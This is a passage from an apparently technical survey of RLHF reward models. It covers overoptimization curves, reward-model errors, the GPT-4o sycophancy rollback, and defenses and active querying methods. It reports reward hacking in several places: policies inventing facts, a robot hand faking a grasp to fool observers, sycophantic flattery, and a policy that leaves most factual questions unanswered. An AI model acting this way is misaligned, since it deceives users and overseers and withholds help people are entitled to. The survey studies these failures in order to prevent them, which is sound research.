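Ordinary reward models handled new wording better than implicit ones, but not new subjects. They were less accurate than implicit ones on mathematics and code after training on chat, and neither kind did much better than random guessing on chat and code after training on mathematics. A developer who wants rewards for a new kind of task may therefore need human judgments of that task, even with a reward model that is nearly perfect on an old one.

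## What is lost: errors in the learned judge and errors it inherits

The last premise is that the reward model's errors stay tolerable when training pushes the policy toward high scores. Some of these errors come from amortization, because the reward model mispredicts what people would say. Others are inherited from people, when the reward model correctly predicts a judgment that is itself wrong. Asking people for every reward would remove only the first kind.

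Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured only added errors, but they mention a robot hand that illustrates the inherited kind, having learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. This fooled the people watching, so they would presumably also have rewarded it if they had given every reward live.

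### Why training finds overrated answers

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still mislead training. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a policy has three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The reward model's score gives 60% of the weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Only the third answer has that feature, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst answer scores highest.

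On the policy's own answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.82, because the overrated answer is so rare. But the best policy under the KL penalty, as in the college example, weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
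| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

With the stronger penalty, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement. With the weaker penalty, the policy usually gives the worst answer. A person rating answers during training would have marked that answer down whenever it came up, unless the confident tone misled them too.

Random errors do less damage. If a score is true quality plus independent random error, a very high score is probably partly luck. When quality and error follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so the policy still improves, but by less than its scores suggest. Gao and colleagues expect actual declines in quality to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data,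 the reward model may keep rewarding length after the policy has started to ramble.

### The overoptimization curves

Measuring this decline with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in their place. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs, and optimized a policy against them. The gold model let them measure the true reward of any answer without human judges.

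Under strong optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The true reward fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects the early gain, and $b$ reflects the errors that eventually undo it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues used tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt to choose the best-of-$n$ formula, which then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers.

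Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ for best-of-$n$. The true reward peaks at $d = 5$, where it is $5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 2.5$, and falls back to zero at $d = 10$. In general, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ and its height is $a^2/(4b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so with these values a developer would never see the decline. With $b = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at only 1, at $d = 2$, or about 147 answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the last.

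Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and a higher peak. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

### Results with newer models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much additional labels help. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could produce. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labels by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted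 almost as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ did not.

Their explanation treats the true rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons can only help a policy pick out good answers among those that people compared, and the best of many draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt, then

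$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The bound assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose which answers to compare, so it may not hold for a developer who updates the reward model with well-chosen new queries.

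In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what policies learn to exploit by training small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models built from the same two model families. They defined true reward as the average score from two larger Skywork reward models. With an ordinary KL penalty, true reward leveled off instead of collapsing, but by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the improvement in the reward model's score came with no matching improvement in true reward.

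The researchers then asked the policies neutral factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
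| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident, specific answers higher, so policies trained against it made things up. The Llama reward model scored answers higher when they looked diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons, so no one could have predicted these different failures from their accuracy.

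*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to testing live reward against a learned judge. A strong Claude model stood in for the human expert and graded every answer during training. This raised the expert's score, on a 100-point scale, by 39 points for short stories and 18 points for plans of alignment experiments. When the weaker model being trained also served as the judge, with the same grading instructions, training achieved at best 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans. Overoptimization set in within a few hundred steps. Even with direct expert reward, long training eventually made the answers repetitive.

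### Why accuracy is not enough

A reward model can also slow training even when it ranks every answer correctly. In the earlier policy with two equally likely answers, the gradient is 0.25 times the difference between their rewards. A reward model that gives A 0.51 and B 0.50 ranks them correctly, but the gradient is 100 times smaller than with rewards of 1 and 0. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example. It wouldn't help if the reward model gave clearly different scores only to answers the policy rarely writes, and nearly the same score to the likely ones.

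Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the rewards for the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least on the order of

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

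To test this, Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but gave more varied scores. On a common scale, the variance was 0.11 for the perfectly accurate model and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the ordinary ones. The true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with the perfectly accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the ordinary models even worked better than training with the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

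Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the ordinary reward models, true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall. The result still complicates the case for live querying, because a person who gives nearly every answer a 4 out of 5 also provides a weak gradient. It also complicates reusing a reward model, because the variance in reward depends on which answers the policy tends to write. In further experiments, the best public reward model for one policy was not the best for another.

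Some errors are useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre answer if it gives that answer more often than the best one. A reward model that underrates the mediocre answer helps the policy move on. They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers do little harm, but how improbable an answer must be depends on how long training lasts. A rare, overrated answer can therefore be harmless in a short run but become the policy's usual answer in a long one. Reward model accuracy usually predicted the results of RLHF better when Shang and colleagues weighted harmful mistakes more heavily, though the correlation could still be weak.

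### Errors that people pass on

Sycophancy is the best-studied inherited error. A sycophantic model agrees with what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume an ideal reward model that predicts raters perfectly, and ask what training does with a slight bias toward agreement. Say that a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree with a user's false belief and the rest correct it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

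$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model turns that preference into a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 98% of the time afterward, and one that agreed 1% of the time would end up at 37%.

Live comparisons by the same raters would push the policy in the same direction, because agreeing answers would win more often than they lost.

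Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is in public reward models. They used many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

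These measurements can't show whether the reward models learned the bias from raters or mispredicted the raters' judgments. Wang and colleagues found a clear case of misprediction. Their reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer followed a user's wrong suggestion, although the true reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did. Because the scores barely differed, training didn't make the policies any more sycophantic.

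A bias toward confident answers would work the same way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. Agreement between raters offers little protection against shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may share the resulting biases, and checks for disagreement will miss them.

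### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this reward, together with changes involving memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

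The tests before release are better evidence about live judgment. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call." Those users judged the model directly, with no reward model in between, and still approved of it, so asking them for every reward would probably not have prevented the problem.

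### What a single number leaves out

People can usually explain why they dislike an answer, but a score leaves out the explanation. Ye and Benton tested how much explanations help by training two reward models on equal numbers of expert judgments of short stories. One learned to write the expert's full critique before giving a score, and the other learned only the scores. Training with the critique model achieved the full gain available from direct expert reward. Training with the score-only model led to overoptimization within 200 steps every time, even after they updated the reward model on new answers.

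A single score also doesn't show how uncertain the reward model is. A middling score can mean that an answer is mediocre or that the reward model has no basis for judging it, and the policy gradient update is the same in both cases. A distributional reward model can represent some of this uncertainty, but a person can also decline to judge or ask for a source.

People can also object to problems that nobody told them to look for. Anyone who asked a few factual questions of the Llama policy that left 98% of such questions unanswered would soon notice that something was wrong, but the reward model kept scoring its answers. Live judging keeps this advantage only if people can do more than enter a number. The GPT-4o testers could describe their unease, which a user with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could not do.

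### Defenses and their limits

The KL penalty is the standard defense, but the evidence for it is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping. The policy moved less, but its true reward at a given KL divergence was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a collapse in their runs. In single runs with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.05, true reward ended at most 0.007 standard deviations below its peak, compared with 0.067 when $\beta$ was 0.001.

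The KL penalty can fail if the reward model enormously overrates a few answers. The policy can then raise its average score by making those answers slightly more likely, which adds little KL divergence. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the starting model's behavior, good or bad. In an experiment with verifiable rewards in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made the policy exploit flaws in the reward less often than the starting model did. A strong KL penalty undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

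Another defense is to limit the reward for extreme scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* replaces the raw score with the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer, which lies between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above it gets 0.99995, so training pushes the policy only weakly toward the higher score.

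Developers can also train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions of such an ensemble, one that uses the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If three models give an answer 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the first version gives it −0.5. But an answer that all three overrate keeps its high score. Models with the same training data or underlying language model tend to make similar mistakes, so ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. They also can't correct a bias that all the raters share. Running several models takes more compute, although *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that reduces this by having the members share most of one network.

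Early stopping depends on detecting when the true reward has peaked, which the reward model can't do. In one of their methods, Ye and Benton collected 100 new expert judgments every 50 steps and stopped when the expert's score fell by more than a standard deviation. Stopping late is risky because they found overoptimization difficult to reverse. For a run of 10,000 steps like Meta's, this schedule would take 20,000 judgments and cost $2,000 to $14,000 at the Skywork prices, far less than judging all 5.12 million answers.

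A developer can also mix true rewards into training. Wang and colleagues audited randomly chosen answers. For each one, they replaced the reward model's score with the true reward and subtracted a penalty if the score had been much too high. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20%, with the expected penalty unchanged, increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. But in a run like Meta's, auditing 20% of the answers would take about a million human judgments.

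Audits and early stopping both rely on the new judgments being right, so they don't help when the judges share the bias. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with a 60% preference for agreement, subtracting 0.41 would cancel the bias. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a detector for such agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors as it does a reward model's.

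## Updating the reward model and choosing what to ask

Most of these defenses leave the reward model unchanged during training. A developer can instead update it as the policy trains, by having people judge a few of the current policy's outputs. The reward model scores the rest. How well this works depends on how often people judge new outputs and which ones they see.

### Labels from an old policy

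A reward model is stale when it was trained on labels for an old policy's outputs and now has to score different outputs from the current policy. The labels are still correct, but they don't cover the new outputs.

More labels on the same kind of answer may not improve the reward model. Suppose an answer's quality is $4L - L^2$, where $L$ is its length in hundreds of words, so that quality peaks at 200 words. The starting policy writes answers of 50 and 150 words, worth 1.75 and 3.75 points. A reward model that can only fit a straight line learns to add 2 points per 100 words, which matches these comparisons perfectly. Training then makes the answers longer, until the policy writes 250 and 350 words, worth 3.75 and 1.75 points. People now prefer the shorter answer 88% of the time, but the reward model predicts they will prefer the longer one 88% of the time. A million more labels on the old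 answers would not change the reward model's slope.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the point in general form. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model's best parameters for comparisons of the starting policy's answers, and $\theta^*$ its best parameters for comparisons of the current policy's answers. On the current policy's answers, the expected losses satisfy

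$$\text{loss}(\theta^\circ) \ge \text{loss}(\theta^*).$$

If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best fit is a compromise, even with unlimited labels. The best compromise for one policy's answers is rarely the best for another's, so a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers is usually the best fit for the current policy's answers only at the first policy update.

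Ackermann and colleagues correct for this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. The weight is the importance ratio from the section on latency, applied to both answers:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If both answers have become ten times more likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much. The method retrains the reward model only occasionally, because doing so after every policy update would take too much computing. On Reddit summaries and a chatbot dataset, the method beat standard PPO and DPO.

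Large weights also make the fit noisier. The paper's proven bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest possible weight is ten times as big, keeping the same bound therefore takes about 100 times as many labels. Reweighting also can't help much when the old policy almost never wrote the kind of answer in question. If the labeled data contain no 350-word answers, someone has to judge a few.

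### Asking throughout training

Christiano and colleagues tested training without new labels by collecting every comparison at the start. To isolate the effect, they replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of the game's reward from the early clips, and the agent maximized that part.

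In the main experiments, raters labeled throughout training but at a falling rate. The rate roughly halved each time the number of timesteps doubled, so each doubling received about the same number of labels. This gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt later. The schedule seems to have mattered, since one simulated robot made irregular progress after a contractor departed from the schedule. In Atari, human labels often worked only as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. One possible reason is that contractors worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations.

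Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare three schedules for training language models with RLHF. Offline RLHF collects every label on the starting policy's responses, trains the reward model once and then trains the policy. Periodic RLHF works in rounds, with people judging responses from the latest policy in each one. Bai and colleagues trained a helpful and harmless assistant this way in 2022, and people usually cite their work as evidence that rounds improve performance. Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch of labels.

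Shorter rounds work better but take more computation. In the DeepMind experiments, each round lasted 25,600 labels, after which both models started again from their initial parameters and trained on all the labels so far. With 200,000 labels there are about eight rounds, so the reward model processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds' worth of labels, 4.5 times as many as in offline RLHF. Halving the length of the rounds would raise this to 8.5 times. Online RLHF avoids the repetition by adjusting the existing models.

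Other methods update the reward model without collecting new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one that improves the reward model using groups of the current policy's responses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques and a second model scores them. At every iteration, the second model first trains on the examples that have human feedback, then scores critiques for the rest. These methods may make better use of existing labels, but they can't add information about what people think of the new outputs.

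New labels don't guarantee success either. Ye and Benton's score-only reward model led to overoptimization despite them.

### One step of Efficient Exploration at Scale

The DeepMind method combines online updates with a rule for choosing which responses people compare. The policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the reward model starts from the same network. One step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
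2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all reading the same internal representation of the text, predicts which response a rater would choose in each possible pair. There are 120 pairs per prompt. The pair whose predictions vary most goes to the rater.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model, and then the ensemble.
4. The updated reward model provides rewards for two pairs per prompt, the pair that the rater judged and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. These rewards update the policy.
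5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, which no rater sees. The reward model picks out the highest and lowest scores, and the second-highest and second-lowest, and the policy updates again.

Each step therefore uses

$$2 \times 64 \times 16 = 2{,}048$$

scored responses for 64 human choices, or 32 per label.

Each response in a pair gets a reward equal to the reward model's predicted probability that it beats the other, minus ½. If the better response has a predicted 88% chance of winning, the rewards are +0.38 and −0.38. Using the rater's live choice directly would give +½ and −½. The policy update uses the reward model's prediction even for the pair the rater has just judged, so an odd choice by the rater affects the policy only as far as it changes the reward model.

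Asghari and colleagues found that the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward. In an ordinary policy gradient, adding a constant has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none. That reasoning doesn't apply to their method because it selects many of the responses by score instead of drawing them at random.

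### What 20,000 labels achieved

The method matches the results of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000, which saves $18,000 to $126,000 at the Skywork prices. It generates about 640,000 responses, but these would cost only about $32 at the earlier estimate for a model of similar size.

The headline projection is much larger. Asghari and colleagues expect a million labels to match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

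$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest offline dataset that they tested. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If either one levels off sooner, the projected gain could be far too high or too low.

The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated rater instead of people. The rater was a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and sampled its choices from them. Its choices were therefore noisy, as people's are, but the noise had exactly the form that the policy's reward model assumes. It didn't simulate moods, fatigue, or differences in taste between groups of people. The same simulator also evaluated the final policies, so the experiment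 doesn't show whether people would have noticed the improvement.

The team also tested the case for a reward model directly, by updating the policy online from the choices alone. The best version they found did somewhat better than offline RLHF but could not compete with the online method that used a reward model. However, they had spent much effort tuning that method, and other researchers report more promising results without a reward model. The comparison is still the right one for testing the argument from generalization, because both online methods could collect choices about fresh responses.

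Querying raters frequently during training brings back some of the delay that a reward model is supposed to remove. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 pauses training about 313 times. If 64 raters label one item each per batch and take two minutes, the pauses total more than ten hours. That is tolerable, but the raters have to be available when each batch arrives, whereas offline RLHF can collect all its labels before training starts.

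### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

Active querying means choosing questions by how informative their answers are expected to be. In a simple version, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and thought that a developer should ideally estimate the value of the information in each answer.

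One difficulty is that a reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. It may not have seen enough labels, which more labels would fix. Or the two responses may be so close that people themselves would split, and no number of labels will turn a coin flip into a confident prediction. An ensemble can help to tell these apart. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use a standard decomposition, in which $p_k$ is the prediction of ensemble member $k$, $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.69 for a 50-50 prediction:

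$$\text{reducible uncertainty} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

If half of the members give response A a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, the average prediction is 50% and the first term is 0.69. Each member is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.20, so the remaining 0.49 comes from disagreement between members, which a label could reduce. If every member instead predicts 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the reducible part is zero.

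DeepMind's rule also selects for disagreement, which it measures by the variance of the predictions. For a test prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Variance was highest for "positive" and "Neutral.", where a rater's choice would settle which answer was right.

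### Near-ties or large gaps

Once a method can measure uncertainty, it still needs a rule for using it, and the research disagrees about which pairs are best. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend close calls. Their goal is a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how large a gap is once its direction is clear. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 points, give or take 2, for one pair, and 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the first response is almost certainly better. The second pair could go either way. Their rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

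$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|,$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Their rule can require far fewer labels. In one constructed problem with $d$ unrelated pairs, all but one have a gap of 1, and the other is a near-tie with a gap of $\epsilon$. A method based only on the margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps collecting labels for every pair until the hardest one is resolved. Their rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rule also produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, although only the final layer of the reward model was trainable.

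Close comparisons take many raters to settle, however. With a reward gap of 0.2, people pick the better response only 55% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 270 raters to be right 95% of the time. With a gap of 2, three raters are enough. Mistakes about near-ties also harm the policy less, since the two responses are almost equally good.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that large gaps work better for training a policy. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an ensemble predicted their quality, and a selection rule chose two for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then used each set of comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on four benchmarks for the policy and one for the reward model:

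| Which pair the judge compares | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than random pairs did. Pairs with a large gap between the two responses produced a much better policy, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a large gap provides a cleaner signal than two strong responses do. The choice of pairs mattered less for the reward model. Random selection did well, which they attribute to its diversity, and active selection still needed about 40,000 labels to match the full dataset collected without it.

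These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the best pair to ask about and the best pair to train on can be different. In the DeepMind method, people judge the pair with the most uncertain prediction, but the policy also trains on the responses with the highest and lowest scores. It can do this because the reward model can score pairs that nobody has judged. Without a reward model, the policy would have to train on the same pairs that people judge.

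### Asking only where the ensemble disagrees

The DeepMind method asks one question for every prompt in its first batch, even if the ensemble already agrees on the answer. Singhal and colleagues don't send those prompts to the rater. Their policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 ensemble members votes for the response it scores highest. The prompt goes to the rater if the votes are widely spread; if they are concentrated, the ensemble labels the pair of responses it can predict most confidently. The threshold adapts to each batch. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's, so that it doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

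Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 81,800 judgments, compared with 192,000 for online DPO, which sends every prompt to the rater. AERO also reached higher win rates for the same number of judgments. Sending the same share of prompts at random worked worse in all three runs, so part of the benefit came from how AERO chose the prompts.

Results on an independent benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, are more mixed. With scores corrected for length, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.3% with AERO and 12.9% with online DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.4% with AERO and 40.5% with online DPO, but an earlier active method also reached 44.4%, using about 50% more judgments than AERO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the differences between AERO, online DPO and the starting model were too small to show which was best.

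The ensemble's own labels agreed with the rater 76.4% of the time. A theorem in *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) implies that if a share $\varepsilon$of labels are wrong at random, each label counts for at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one. At 76.4% accuracy, that is 0.28, so four of the ensemble's labels are worth about one of the rater's. They take almost no effort to produce, so they are well worth using if their errors are random. But a reward model's errors usually aren't random, and a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

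### The price of choosing

Choosing questions takes extra computation because the policy has to write many responses that no rater will see. AERO's three runs took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computation costs $186 and avoids 110,200 judgments, so selection saves money if a judgment costs more than about 0.17 cents. It saves about $11,000 if human judgments cost 10 cents each, but with an AI judge at 0.1 cents per judgment, asking about everything would be cheaper.

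Selection may also bring little or no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and AI judges as raters. The method barely improved win rates over random selection, and each round of querying and updating took 20 times as long. The paper suggests that responses from the current policy are already informative, so selection can add little. This would help explain the larger gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the candidates came from 30 models.

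However, the method that Oh and colleagues tested had no separate reward model or ensemble. It picked the prompts for which the policy's responses varied most, and that variation is a poor guide to whether a developer already knows what people prefer. Active selection did help in one case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on harmlessness. Random selection sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse, and active selection prevented this.

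Selection also makes the labels unrepresentative. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, one rule always paired a small Qwen model's response with a large one's and assumed that the large model's was better. This rule produced the best policy in the main test, with a gain of 13.7 points, but by far the worst reward model, with a gain of 10.0. Training a reward model on responses from only two models does little to teach it what makes other responses good.

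Filters against noise can remove disagreement that a developer should know about. AERO discards pairs as ambiguous if its ensemble members typically predict a split between 29% and 71%. But the average majority in MultiPref was 63%, so AERO would discard a typical comparison in that dataset if its ensemble predicted the votes accurately. The filter improved results only slightly in the experiments. Its value with human raters is unknown because the simulated rater always answered the same question the same way, leaving no noise to filter out.

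Active querying also makes statistical guarantees harder to obtain. The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers, and in active querying it does. The version of their method with a full guarantee therefore asks all the selected questions a second time and fits the final reward model to the new answers, which roughly doubles the number of labels in the main phase. Their simpler rule skips this step.

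The most serious bias comes from confident mistakes. A method that asks only about uncertain cases will never ask about a response that the whole ensemble overrates, and training tends to lead the policy to those responses. Xu and colleagues reserve part of their budget for such cases. They have the policy solve each reasoning problem several times and send the problems with inconsistent answers to a human. They also send some problems with consistent answers, if the policy's internal representation of them is far from those of problems whose answers people have already confirmed. After four rounds, this raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% for random selection and 39.4% for the best other active method. This approach can still miss errors on familiar kinds of problems, so a developer would also need to have people check some outputs at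 random.

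## Live reward from trainers and product users

Some systems take their rewards directly from people. They can do this because some of the reasons for training a reward model don't apply to them. A person training a robot reacts within a second, so the reward arrives with little delay. A popular product can collect millions of reactions a day from people who were using it anyway, so judgments are plentiful and inexpensive.

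### TAMER: modeling a trainer who is still present

In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use the term "evaluative feedback" for the instant reactions of a person who watches an agent perform a task. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an early method that learns from such feedback, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. People watched an agent play Tetris and pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove. The agent learned a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of how the trainer would react to action $a$ in situation $s$, and took whichever action had the highest predicted approval. Each time the trainer gave a signal $h$, the agent corrected the model in proportion to the error, $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$.

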